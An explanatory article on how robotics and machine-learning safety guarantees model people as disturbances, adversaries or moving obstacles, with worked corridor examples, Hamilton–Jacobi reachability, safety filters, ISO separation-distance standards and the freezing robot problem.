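# Modelling people as environment or as agents, and what this does to safety guarantees in robotics and machine learning

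## What counts as environment, disturbance and agent, and what a guarantee promises

A safety guarantee for a robot or a machine-learning model is conditional. If certain assumptions hold, a defined failure never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. When the machine works near people, some of those assumptions are about the people. Engineers have described people as records in a dataset, moving obstacles, disturbances of limited size, partners who respond, strategists with their own interests, and attackers. Each description supports a different guarantee, which can fail when people's behaviour fits another description.

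The choice became pressing once robots began to leave fenced industrial sites for roads, hospitals and homes. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing\* Human-Robot Interaction*, argued that nobody can realistically verify a complete human-robot system, because physical systems are uncertain and people differ too much. A proof therefore needs explicit assumptions about the human, the robot and the place where they meet.

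### State, actions and failure

The mathematical model behind most of these guarantees has five parts. The *state*, written s, lists everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, such as positions and speeds. The robot chooses an action u and the person an action h. A rule f gives the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), h(t))

The *failure set* F contains the states that count as safety failures, and the system stays safe as long as its state never enters F.

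In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) use a rule of this form for AI systems in general, including chatbots. They also give the person an internal state, made up of current beliefs and intentions, which changes during the interaction and which the machine cannot observe directly. They limit h by an *action bound*, the set of actions that the analysis allows the person to take in a given situation. The designer can let the bound include everything the person could possibly do, or narrow it to exclude, for instance, a harmful act by someone who evidently knows the consequences.

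A small example, with illustrative numbers, shows the parts at work. A robot drives along a corridor towards a person at 1.5 m/s. It needs 0.5 s to react, and in that time it covers 0.75 m at full speed. It then brakes at 1.5 m/s², which takes 1 s and another 0.75 m. From the moment the need arises, the robot therefore takes 1.5 s and 1.5 m to stop. The state consists of the gap d between robot and person and the robot's speed v, and the failure set is contact while the robot is moving. If the person stands still, the action bound has a single member, "stay", and a robot with reaction time τ and braking rate b is safe whenever

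d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b)

At 1.5 m/s the right-hand side is 1.5 m, and at half that speed it is 0.56 m. The combinations of gap and speed that satisfy the inequality form the *safe set*, the states from which the robot can avoid failure whatever the person does within the action bound. With a gap of exactly 1.5 m at 1.5 m/s, the robot stops just as it touches the person, so a real design would add a margin.

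*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves several safety properties of robot controllers using a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs. *Static safety* rules out every collision with a stationary obstacle, which is reasonable because the robot is at fault in all of them. If obstacles can move, no controller can rule out every collision, since someone can always run into a robot that has stopped in a corner. *Passive safety* therefore forbids only collisions that happen while the robot is moving, so the robot is not blamed for being hit while stopped. A robot that never leaves its charging station also satisfies passive safety, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their safe robots can reach their destinations.

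### Three places to put a person

Roboticists usually divide the world into the machine under design, its environment and external disturbances. They call the machine the "ego" agent to tell it apart from its neighbours. In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (2026), for example, a filter scales back the ego agent's command until the agent's path avoids every position that nearby agents could reach.

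A person can occupy any of these places. Someone who steers a robotic wheelchair belongs on the machine's side of the line, because the joystick command enters u together with whatever corrections the wheelchair makes. A pedestrian belongs to the environment when the model gives the pedestrian a fixed rule of behaviour with no goal behind it. Suppose that a pedestrian in state s takes action h with probability p(h | s). The designer can then average the pedestrian out:

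P(s′ | s, u) = Σₕ p(h | s) · P(s′ | s, u, h)

The left-hand side no longer contains h. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, usually starts from this form. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the learner's own action. That probability includes the effects of both a colleague's habit of cutting corners and the friction of the floor.

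The pedestrian becomes a disturbance when the designer drops the rule and keeps only a limit or a probability distribution. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) lists the presence of other road users among "disturbances and uncertainties", alongside road curvature. The same paper describes traffic as a multi-agent system, because engineers often use "agent" for anything that moves. In the stricter sense, an agent chooses its actions based on a goal and what it observes, including what the robot does. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) report in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that many current methods treat humans as uncertainty or change in the environment, while others model them explicitly as adversaries, collaborators or agents whose behaviour is uncertain.

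### Disturbances with and without a purpose

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by where they enter. The benchmark has more than sixty simulated tasks for testing whether learned controllers withstand disruption. It can falsify what the learner observes, alter the action the learner sends or change the environment. An *internal dynamic shift* changes the machine's own mechanics, as when the torso of a simulated robot lengthens from 0.3 to 0.5. An *external disturbance* changes the workspace, through wind, friction or human intervention. One task moves the table away from a robot arm, and another adds a second arm that gets in its way. In the corridor, worn brakes would be an internal dynamic shift, and a person who steps forward would be an external disturbance.

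The benchmark also has a random setting, where noise follows a stated distribution, and an adversarial setting, where an opponent picks values from a permitted set to make the learner do badly. Someone hurrying to a meeting is neither random noise nor an opponent, so they fit only under "human intervention", which is listed alongside wind, and the model can't represent why they are hurrying.

*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of multi-robot systems, classifies "stressors" by two criteria. The first is whether the robots have a model of the stressor. If they do, the stressor is *stochastic*, and parameters such as a mean and a standard deviation describe it. If they do not, it is *out-of-distribution*. The second is whether the stressor is *targeted*, meaning that there is intent behind it. A targeted stressor often depends on what the robots do and can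 adapt when they change. Attackers are targeted stressors, but so are human drivers who share the road with automated vehicles. These drivers are making their own journeys and may not cooperate, though they don't intend to harm the vehicles.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted stressors has no effect in Prorok and colleagues' formal scheme, because the same variables describe both. But it matters a good deal for a safety guarantee. Wind does not depend on the robot's software, so last year's wind measurements remain useful after an update. A driver who notices that the new software always yields may start to drive differently, and last year's measurements of driving would then be out of date.

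The standard setting for a classifier in machine learning is simpler, with no state and no actions that affect what comes next. Cases are drawn independently from a single unknown distribution D, which is the same for the training data, the test data and the cases met in use. D includes the behaviour of people, who wrote the emails, walked past the cameras and applied for the loans. Under these assumptions, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error rate on 10,000 fresh test cases is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The guarantee requires D to stay the same whatever the classifier does, but people can change D by reacting to its decisions.

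### Reading a guarantee

Tools that construct robot controllers automatically often work from a formula φₑ ⇒ φ_g, where φₑ collects the assumptions about the robot and its environment and φ_g states the goal (as Tumova and colleagues explain). Bajcsy and Fisac's main theorem, which has the same form, concerns safety filters, mechanisms that replace an action if it would lead towards failure. If the interaction starts in a state that the filter's check accepts, and everything the person does lies within the action bound, then the system never enters the failure set. Engineers call the full list of assumptions the *operational design domain*. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), it includes the rule of motion, the set of possible disturbances and the perception system, so assumptions about people are listed with assumptions about cameras and brakes.

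The formula φₑ ⇒ φ_g is true whenever the assumptions φₑ are false. A robot that startled people into breaking the assumptions would therefore satisfy the formula without achieving the goal, so a designer has to check that the robot does not itself cause the violation.

The strength of a guarantee lies in its quantifiers, the phrases "there is", "for every" and "for most". A worst-case guarantee has this form:

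There is a robot policy that keeps s(t) outside F at every time t, whatever the person does within the action bound.

The claim that every behaviour has a safe response is much weaker than the claim that one response is safe for every behaviour. Suppose that a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor wide enough for two. Whichever side the person takes, the other side is safe for the robot, but no side that the robot fixes in advance is safe for every choice the person might make. A policy is a rule that picks the robot's action from what the robot knows at the time. If the policy reacts to what the robot sees, its guarantee falls between these two claims, and how close it comes to the weaker one depends on how early the robot sees the person commit to a side.

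A statistical guarantee covers most draws from a distribution rather than every possible behaviour. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023) assumes that the paths of the people or vehicles around a robot are random draws from an unknown distribution. It keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen level by using conformal prediction, which sets a margin around a forecast from the size of past forecasting errors. The method still requires that the robot's presence does not drastically change how the others move, and the paper supports this for its own experiments by argument and test. A 1 per cent limit on collisions is also an average over the distribution, so a robot could meet it and still fail nearly every time for a small group of people, perhaps wheelchair users.

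The third form, "for every behaviour consistent with this goal", is still a "for every" guarantee, but it covers a smaller set of behaviours. If a designer assumes that a person who wants to reach the far door unhurt will not step in front of a robot that is too close to stop, the robot can be allowed to pass at a smaller distance. The guarantee then depends on the person's motive and attention, since someone reading a phone may have the same goal and step out anyway.

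A guarantee that holds in the worst case over a wide bound on actions also holds for every narrower bound within it, including one that allows only the actions a given goal would produce. It means that the probability of failure is zero under any distribution of behaviours within the wide bound. None of these weaker guarantees implies the worst-case one.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that a limit on a disturbance and a distribution over the same range are different assumptions in practice too. They added noise between 0.2 and 0.8 to the observations of a simulated four-legged robot. In one condition the noise was uniformly random. In the other, a large language model was given the task, current state and reward, and set the noise within the same limits. The robot's performance fell further with the language model's noise. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because the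 model timed the noise effectively or because it tended to produce large values, but either would invalidate an analysis that assumed uniform noise.

Tumova and colleagues point out that overestimating the possible disturbances can leave a robot with no feasible plan, while underestimating them might lead to catastrophic failure. For an underwater vehicle in uncertain currents, they compute the largest set of disturbances under which the vehicle can still complete its task, and the operator judges whether the day's sea conditions fall within that set. In the corridor example, the corresponding limit is the fastest approach by the person that the robot can tolerate, which is zero when the gap is 1.5 m.

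### False assumptions and broken guarantees

Suppose the robot starts to react when it is 1.5 m away, the person takes a step towards it, and they collide while it is still braking. The guarantee remains true because it covers only a stationary person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues state the general rule that a system's behaviour is no longer guaranteed once the input violates the assumption. Assumptions about the machine can fail in the same way. If worn brakes deliver 1.2 m/s² instead of 1.5, the robot needs 1.69 m to stop and hits a person who has not moved.

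A guarantee is broken when every assumption holds and the failure happens anyway. For example, a designer who forgot the reaction time would certify a gap of 0.75 m. The robot would cover that distance before the brakes engaged and would hit a motionless person at the full 1.5 m/s. Checking the derivation would expose this error, but it could not reveal that a person was about to take a step. Mitsch and colleagues make the same distinction about their proofs, which can establish that a model contains no errors of the relevant kind but cannot show that the model is realistic. Evidence for that has to come from observing people and robots.

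Statistical guarantees make it harder to tell whether the guarantee has been broken or the distribution has changed. Even if the true collision rate is exactly the promised 1 per cent, a hundred independent encounters will produce three or more collisions about 8 per cent of the time, so three collisions do not prove either.

Assumptions about people can also become false over time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that as people get used to machines, they grow less cautious around them, cutting corners and leaving less room. One remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that checks the proof's assumptions against what happens and can stop the robot when they no longer hold. In the corridor, a monitor could detect the person's first step at once, but the robot would still need 1.5 m to stop. The robot must already have that extra distance before the person moves, so the designer must have allowed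 for the step in the action bound.

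## People as disturbances with known limits

To allow for the person's step in advance, a designer can limit how fast people may approach and assume nothing else about them. Suppose that the person in the corridor may walk towards the robot at any speed up to w = 1.6 m/s. The robot still needs 1.5 s and 1.5 m to stop. In 1.5 s the person can cover 2.4 m, so the robot has to start reacting when the gap is 3.9 m. For a robot with speed v, reaction time τ and braking rate b, the safe set becomes

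d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b) + w(τ + v/b)

The new term is the person's top speed multiplied by the robot's stopping time. A robot can also use the condition to choose its speed. With a gap of 3 m, it may drive at up to 1.13 m/s. Even a very slow robot needs a gap of 0.8 m, because the person can walk that far before the brakes engage. Under this condition, the robot could not move at all in a crowd where people pass closer than that.

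Published analyses set very different limits. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, let people walk at 0.8 m/s in a study of indoor navigation. Another author of the same name, Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, simulates a road crossing where a pedestrian can reach 2 m/s along one axis and a Segway rider 8 m/s. In the corridor these limits would require the following gaps:

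| Fastest approach allowed | Gap needed by a robot at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 (person stands still) | 1.5 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 2.7 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 3.9 m |
| 2 m/s | 4.5 m |
| 8 m/s | 13.5 m |
| No limit | No gap is enough |

Without an assumed limit on the person's speed, the person could cross any distance before the robot stopped, so only a robot that never moved would be safe.

These distances also assume Mitsch and colleagues' definition of passive safety, which counts contact as a failure only while the robot is moving. If every contact counted, no state would be safe, since a person can walk into a stopped robot and reversing would only delay the contact. A person walking at 1.6 m/s takes 39 s to catch a robot that starts 3.9 m away and reverses at 1.5 m/s. The narrower definition suits machines that are harmless at rest, but would not suit a robot that stops across the path of a cyclist.

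### The value of a state

In the corridor, the robot's best response is obviously to brake, and the person's worst action is to walk straight at it. On a road or in a furnished room, neither is obvious, so worst-case analysis has to compute both. It starts from a *margin function* g(s), which is negative exactly when the state s is in the failure set. For collisions, g can be the distance between robot and person. For robots meant to touch people, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes the margin 1 − F/Fₘₐₓ, where F is the contact force and Fₘₐₓ is the largest force allowable in that context.

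The *value* V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will ever reach from s if the robot acts as well as it can and the person's actions are as bad for it as they can be. A set of lecture slides, Intent Robotics Lab's *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, defines it as

V(s) = max over robot policies, min over human policies, of the smallest g(s(t)) for t ≥ 0

There are far too many policies to compare one by one. The Isaacs equation reduces the problem to a single step:

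V(s) = min{ g(s), max_u min_h V(f(s, u, h)) }

For each robot action u, the calculation finds the human action h that leads to the next state with the lowest value. It then picks the u for which that lowest value is highest. The value of s is the smaller of the resulting value and the current margin g(s), because a later recovery can't undo an earlier failure.

In the corridor example, g is the gap d. The analysis works backwards from the moment the robot stops, since contact after that doesn't count.

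- When the robot has stopped, V = d.
- Half a second earlier, it is braking at 0.75 m/s. In the remaining time it covers 0.19 m and the person 0.8 m, so V = d − 0.99.
- A second before the stop, it is at 1.5 m/s and the brakes are just engaging. The extra half-second costs 0.56 m of robot travel and 0.8 m of walking, so V = d − 2.35.
- One and a half seconds before the stop, it is at 1.5 m/s and has only begun to react. This half-second costs 0.75 m and 0.8 m, so V = d − 3.9.

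The safe set is all states with V ≥ 0, which at full speed means a gap of at least 3.9 m, as before. For more complicated systems, a computer divides the state space into a grid, starts with V = g at every grid point and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

The equation comes from the theory of differential games, in which two players with opposed aims steer the same system through time. Rufus Isaacs set out the theory in his book *Differential Games* (1965), with applications to warfare and pursuit. In 2005 Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published a formulation that uses such games to compute *reachable sets*, the states that a system can get to, or from which a player can force it somewhere. The slides from Intent Robotics Lab credit this paper, among others, with the adversarial model now common in human-robot interaction. Engineers call the method *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*,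 after a type of equation from classical mechanics. In continuous time, with f now giving the rate of change of the state, the version that Hu and colleagues solve is

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_h ∇V · f(s, u, h), g(s) − V } = 0

The states outside the safe set form the *backward reachable tube*. The person can force a failure from any of these states, whatever the robot does.

### Building the filter

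A safety filter uses the value function to check each action u that the robot's planner proposes. It computes the lowest value that the next state could have for any h in the action bound. If that value is at least zero, the robot carries out u. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action for which the lowest value is highest.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose V(s) ≥ 0 now. By the Isaacs equation, g(s) ≥ 0, so the system is not in the failure set. The equation also implies that at least one robot action keeps V ≥ 0 at the next step for every permitted human action. The filter either approves an action with this property or supplies one, so V ≥ 0 at the next step and the argument repeats. The planner can be anything, including an unverified neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on how it works.

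In the corridor, the filter would let the robot drive at 1.5 m/s until the gap fell to 3.9 m, then make it brake. If the person turned out to be standing still, the robot could instead slow down and continue at whatever speed the gap allowed. Hu describes other designs that blend the planner's action smoothly with the safe one, or simulate ahead to check that a safe escape remains.

The induction also holds only if the computer has the right state, the right model of motion and enough time to compute. Pagliarani and colleagues list these conditions, along with the power of the motors, among those that filter guarantees depend on. They add that if a filter intervenes only at the boundary of the safe set, it may find no feasible action, or may interrupt the robot abruptly when the planner keeps proposing unsafe motions. They recommend giving the planner its own safety constraints so that it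 seldom needs correcting.

### What neural networks gain and lose

Grid computation quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Hu and colleagues needed about 26 minutes and 1.2 GB to compute the value function of a robot with four state variables (two coordinates, speed and heading) in a room with fixed obstacles. With 100 grid points per variable, a four-variable state needs 100 million points, and the 18-variable state in Hu's road crossing would need 10³⁶.

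A neural network can learn an approximation of V without a grid, usually by playing the robot against a simulated opponent many times. This makes the 18-number problem manageable. But the induction above requires the Isaacs equation to hold at every state, and a trained network satisfies it only approximately. If the network overestimates V at some state, the filter may approve an action that leads to a state from which the robot cannot escape. Hu notes that neural safety filters come with no guarantee for the complete system.

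Testing can recover a statistical guarantee. In a method by Lin and Bansal that Hu builds on, the tester draws N starting states at random from the set that the network rates as safe, simulates each one and counts the failures, k. If

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

then, with confidence of at least 1 − β, the probability of failure from a random starting state in that set is at most ε. For a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs 299 simulations without a failure, or 473 with one.

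This guarantee is much weaker than the original. It allows a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, and because that rate is an average, the failures could all occur in one kind of encounter. Lin and Bansal studied a single machine with nobody else present. The treatment of people also changes, because someone has to program the behaviour of any person in the simulation, and the result holds only for that behaviour. If a learned opponent never discovered the most dangerous move, the test would overstate the filter's safety.

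### Why the person's motive drops out

Within the same action bound, a guarantee against an adversary is equivalent to a guarantee against arbitrary behaviour. Worst-case analysis is therefore relevant to people who mean no harm, although papers in this field can suggest otherwise by describing the person as an opponent, an attacker or a pursuer.

1. A guarantee against arbitrary behaviour covers every sequence of actions that a person could produce without leaving the action bound.
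2. An adversary who stays within the bound produces one of these sequences, however clever or well informed the adversary may be. A robot that is safe against arbitrary behaviour is therefore safe against an adversary.
3. If any sequence within the bound leads to failure, an ideal adversary, who wants the failure and can work out how to cause it, will choose that sequence. If the robot is safe against the ideal adversary, no such sequence exists, and the robot is safe against arbitrary behaviour.

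The two guarantees therefore hold for exactly the same robots in the same states. The Isaacs equation contains a minimum over h but no term for why a person would choose that h. Someone who accidentally steps backwards into the robot's path can make the same move as a saboteur. The slides from Intent Robotics Lab also include effects not caused by people, combining friction that is hard to model, external forces and other agents into a single disturbance d with a single set of permitted values.

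The third premise is about an ideal adversary. A real attacker may lack the skill to find the one dangerous sequence, so surviving every attack by a team of testers does not give a robot a worst-case guarantee.

Malice makes no difference to a guarantee that covers every action within a bound. Extra precautions against attackers usually widen the bound. A saboteur might sprint, push the robot or cover its camera, so a designer worried about sabotage has to add these actions to the permitted set. The robot is then equally protected against a running child and a coat that falls over the camera. Motive does matter for statistical guarantees. If one person in a thousand steps out at the worst possible moment, a robot that fails only in that case has a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but with an adversary it would fail every time.

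### Who sees whose move

Given this equivalence, the designer still has to decide what the bound contains and who observes whose action before choosing. Writing the earlier head-on meeting in a corridor wide enough for two as a small game shows why the second decision matters. The person and the robot can each keep to the north or south wall, and the robot can now also stop. The entries are the robot's margin in metres. Stopping has a margin of zero because a stopped robot can't fail.

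| | Person takes north | Person takes south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes north | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Robot takes south | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Robot stops | 0 | 0 |

If the person commits to a side first and the robot sees it, the robot takes the other side and has a margin of 0.6 m. If the robot has to commit first, either side could leave a margin of −0.3 m, so it has to stop. When it is too late to stop, whether the robot can avoid a collision depends only on who commits first.

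In game theory, when the robot is trying to minimise a cost, the *upper value* is the cost if the robot commits first, and the *lower value* is the cost if the person commits first. When the two are equal, the order of moves doesn't matter. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey (2025) developed a planner for robots near people and at first assumed that each side had a best fixed plan against the other, a Nash equilibrium. In a revised version, they recognise that the two values can differ when the motion or the costs are complicated, and they plan for the upper value.

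Committing to a whole plan is more cautious than the Isaacs equation requires. In the equation, the robot also chooses first, but only for one step, after which it sees the new state and chooses again. Suppose the robot in the long corridor is 10 m from the person. If it can react, it may set off at full speed and brake when the gap reaches 3.9 m. If it had to fix its speeds in advance, it would have to start braking within 2.5 s even if the person never moved, because the person might have walked towards it. Christie and Losey reduce this extra caution by replanning at every time step, although each plan still ignores the robot's later chances to react.

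In the original corridor example, the order of moves within a single instant has no effect, because the gap shrinks at the rate v + w and the robot's best choice of v is the same for every w. However, each additional tenth of a second the robot takes to notice the person's approach adds 0.31 m to the distance required at full speed.

A person's ability to observe the robot affects the guarantee only when the robot acts at random. If the robot's policy is deterministic, a worst-case guarantee already covers every sequence of human actions, including those a keen observer would choose. Suppose the robot in the passing game can no longer stop and picks a side by coin toss. A person who has to choose a side without seeing the result will collide with it half the time, whatever they intend, but a person who first sees which way it turns could collide with it every time. A designer who claims a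 50 per cent collision rate must therefore state the assumption that people cannot see the outcome before they move.

### Separation distances in industry

Safety standards for machinery apply worst-case reasoning without using the language of games. ISO 13855 governs how far light curtains and similar safeguards must stand from dangerous machinery, and its current text is the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). According to a summary by a manufacturer of safety equipment, Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the minimum distance is

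S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arm and hand movements, and T is the whole system's response time. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z covers further supplements. For the corridor robot's response time of 1.5 s, K × T is 2.4 m, the part of the 3.9 m that allows for the person's approach. The formula has no term for the machine's own travel because it is written for stationary machines.

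Robots that share a workspace need such a term. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, has a clause on *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops to keep its distance from people. The specification of 2016 calculates the protective separation distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person can cover before the robot has stopped, S_r is the distance the robot travels while it reacts, and S_s is the distance it travels while it brakes. C is the distance a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot. In the corridor, the first three terms are 2.4 m, 0.75 m and 0.75 m, which again total 3.9 m. The other three add the margin that the simple example omits.

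The specification is in transition. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the specification's content has moved into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, which ISO revised in 2025 together with Part 1. The Robot Report, a trade publication, also describes the specification as consolidated into the new edition. But ISO's catalogue (2016) still lists ISO/TS 15066:2016 as current after a 2022 review, and ISO's entry for the new Part 2 (2025) describes the two documents as complementary. National adoption also takes time. The Slovak standards office's notice in ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025) withdraws the 2012 national edition of Part 2 only from 31 March 2027.

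None of these texts covers everything a person might do. According to the scope reproduced by Austrian Standards, ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies to people aged 14 and over. It describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. The standard's bound is therefore a judgement about what workers normally do near machines, and the worst-case calculation takes that judgement as given.

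If someone jogs towards the corridor robot at 3 m/s, the distance the robot needs to stop in time rises to 6 m. A robot that starts to react at 3.9 m would still be moving at about 0.9 m/s when they met, and the guarantee would not cover the collision.

The robot standards are also limited to workplaces. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, and Part 2 excludes any application to which "the public or non-working adults have access". These standards do not cover a child running down a hospital corridor towards a delivery robot, because the corridor is open to the public and the standards assume adults moving more slowly. The 3.9 m can still guide the robot's design, but keeping to it would not show that the robot complies with a standard.

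### Narrowing the worst case

A robot that prepares for every action within a wide bound often gets little done. Slides from Intent Robotics Lab show an automated car that abandons a merge because the other driver could cut it off, even when that driver yields. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots that rely on avoidance alone may halt or withdraw so often that meaningful collaboration becomes impossible. Some designs, such as Hu's filter, infer what kind of person is present and remove unlikely actions from the bound. Others keep the worst-case game but play it over a narrower range of behaviour, or change how early the robot responds.

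Christie and Losey's planner predicts where the person will probably go and considers only human paths whose squared distance from that forecast is at most λ. With λ near zero, the robot relies almost entirely on the forecast, while a very large λ restores the full range of human actions. The planner first solves a simplified version of the game, with linear motion and quadratic costs, for which exact solutions are quick to find. It then improves the result by random search. An inner loop varies the person's path and tends to keep changes that make things worse for the robot, while an outer loop varies the robot's path and tends to keep changes that make things better.

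In simulations with one to ten people, a larger λ produced fewer collisions and longer journeys. Christie and Losey also tested wrong forecasts by simulating people who ignored, avoided or followed the robot, and giving the planner each of the three models in turn. Collisions were generally least frequent when the model matched the behaviour, but no combination reduced the average to zero. A collision was defined as coming within 5 units in an area 200 units wide.

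Twenty-four participants then built a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room. Each spent five minutes with this planner and five with an older method that uses only the simplified game, without knowing which was which. With the new planner, the drone came within 0.5 m of people significantly less often (p < 0.001), and participants rated it as safer. The drone also completed more circuits, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

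These results support the planner as an engineering improvement, but it no longer has a worst-case guarantee. The person must stay within λ of the forecast, and even then a time-limited search may miss the most dangerous path. The paper does give a probability that the search finds a plan close to the best one, which approaches 99 per cent for a margin of one unit in one small example, but this is not a collision rate. The planner also adds up costs over the whole journey, including the cost of slow progress, so quick progress can compensate for a near miss, whereas the value function V records only the single worst moment.

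Hu and colleagues keep the pursuit game and adjust how early the robot responds to it. They compute in advance the states from which a person walking at 0.8 m/s could force a collision within a fixed time. While the robot plans its path, it discards unsafe moves by one of two rules. The plain rule discards a move if the next state has V < 0. The stricter rule also discards moves that use up the margin too quickly, and allows only those with

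V(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · V(now)

with a time step Δt of up to 0.5 s. The number α adapts to the situation, between 0.8 when the robot is close to a person and facing them and 1.2 when it is neither. Over a full half-second step, the robot must therefore keep at least 60 per cent of its margin in the most dangerous situations and 40 per cent in the least dangerous. The adaptation relaxes only the additional caution, since even the most permissive setting is stricter than the plain rule.

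In simulation, a person walked straight towards the robot at 0.8 m/s and did not react to it. With the strict rule, the robot succeeded in all five trials, starting its detour when the person was still about 3.5 m away. It failed all five with the plain rule. Hu and colleagues explain that the plain rule takes effect only when the robot is already near the danger boundary, which is often too late for a robot that turns slowly.

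That failure occurred even though the person never exceeded the speed limit assumed in the analysis. A filter that satisfied the induction argument would not have failed from a safe starting state, so the cause must be a difference between the theorem and the program. Two features of the method could explain it. The value function looks ahead only for a fixed time, and a state that is safe for that long can still lead to an unsafe one. The planner also compares the robot's future positions with the person's current position, although the person can walk 0.4 m in half a second.

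On a real robot, the rules differed mainly in time. The robot patrolled a 9.6 m by 5.4 m room three times while one or two people walked between set points. They followed a script and made way for the robot only when it was standing still. A third planner treated each person as a fixed obstacle at their latest position.

| Planner | Time with one person | Time with two people | Collisions (one person, two people) |
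|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, adaptive α | 157.6 s | 264.3 s | 0, 0 |
| Plain rule | 118.2 s | 171.3 s | 0, 0 |
| Person as fixed obstacle | 111.5 s | 134.9 s | 1, 3 |

With two people in the room, the strict rule took almost twice as long as the planner that ignored their movement, and over 50 per cent longer than the plain rule, which had no collisions either. The trial was too small to show which of the two rules is safer on a real robot. Each patrol had four legs, so the robot completed twelve in each condition. Twelve legs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 22 per cent per leg at 95 per cent confidence. The people also followed a script in which they stepped around a stopped robot, so the trial did not include a person walking head-on at the robot, the case in which the plain rule had failed in simulation.

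## People as moving obstacles and people who make way

People often step aside for a moving robot, unlike the scripted walkers in Hu and colleagues' patrol trial. A planner that allows for this can send the robot towards a gap that does not exist yet, but the robot's safety then depends on correctly predicting that the gap will open.

An *independent prediction* forecasts a person's path from what the person has done so far, regardless of the robot's plan. The person is then a moving obstacle, part of the environment. A *response-dependent prediction* takes the robot's plan as an input, so it may forecast that the same person will walk on if the robot waits but step aside if it keeps coming. Such a model can represent the person as an agent with a goal or as following a rule such as "step aside at 2 m".

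### A forecast in place of a limit

Suppose the person in the corridor has been walking towards the robot at a steady 0.8 m/s, and the planner assumes this will continue. The robot then has to start reacting at 2.7 m, the same distance as for a person who can walk no faster than 0.8 m/s. But the guarantee based on the speed limit covers every approach up to 0.8 m/s, whereas one based on an independent prediction of a single path holds only if the person keeps to that path.

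If the person speeds up to 1.6 m/s just as the gap reaches 2.7 m, the two collide about 0.9 s later, with the robot still moving at 0.88 m/s. Updating the forecast many times a second doesn't help, because the robot has too little room to stop even when it reacts the moment the person speeds up.

When paths cross, a person slowing down can be just as dangerous. Someone who is 0.8 m short of the robot's path and walking at 0.8 m/s will be 0.8 m past it when the robot arrives in two seconds, so the robot can plan to pass behind them. If they halve their speed to look at a phone, they will be on that path when the robot arrives.

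### Why robots freeze

Most planners allow for such errors by predicting a region that grows with time instead of a single path. If the forecast of a person's velocity may be wrong by 0.3 m/s in any direction, the region is 0.6 m across after one second and 3 m across after five, which is wider than many corridors. Worst-case regions grow faster. Someone who can walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a 32 m² disc within two seconds.

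In a crowd, these regions can overlap until they block every route to the destination. The robot then stops or makes a long detour, even though the people around it cross the same space without difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*.

An obvious remedy is to predict each person more accurately, and many roboticists tried it. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that it could not work in general, even if the predictions were perfect:

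1. Suppose that the planner knows the exact future path of each of n people. The cost of a robot path is its length plus penalties for collisions with those people.
2. Another person can block a free path or add a penalty but can't open up a new path, so the lowest achievable cost never falls as n grows.
3. The area is fixed. Once enough people are moving through it, no free path is left.
4. Uncertainty about where people will go only enlarges the space that the robot has to avoid, so imperfect predictions cannot do better.

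For example, suppose three people, each 0.6 m wide, walk abreast down a 2.4 m wide corridor towards a robot that is 0.5 m wide. If they are evenly spaced, they leave four gaps of 0.15 m, and the robot can't pass even if it knows their paths to the millimetre. If they move together against one wall when they see the robot, they leave a single gap of 0.6 m and the robot fits through. Trautman shows a recorded example of pedestrians doing this for someone walking the other way.

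The argument is sound for dense enough crowds, but it does not establish the density at which freezing begins. Better predictions help in a sparse crowd. The argument also does not cover the option of waiting until the crowd thins, which would only delay the robot.

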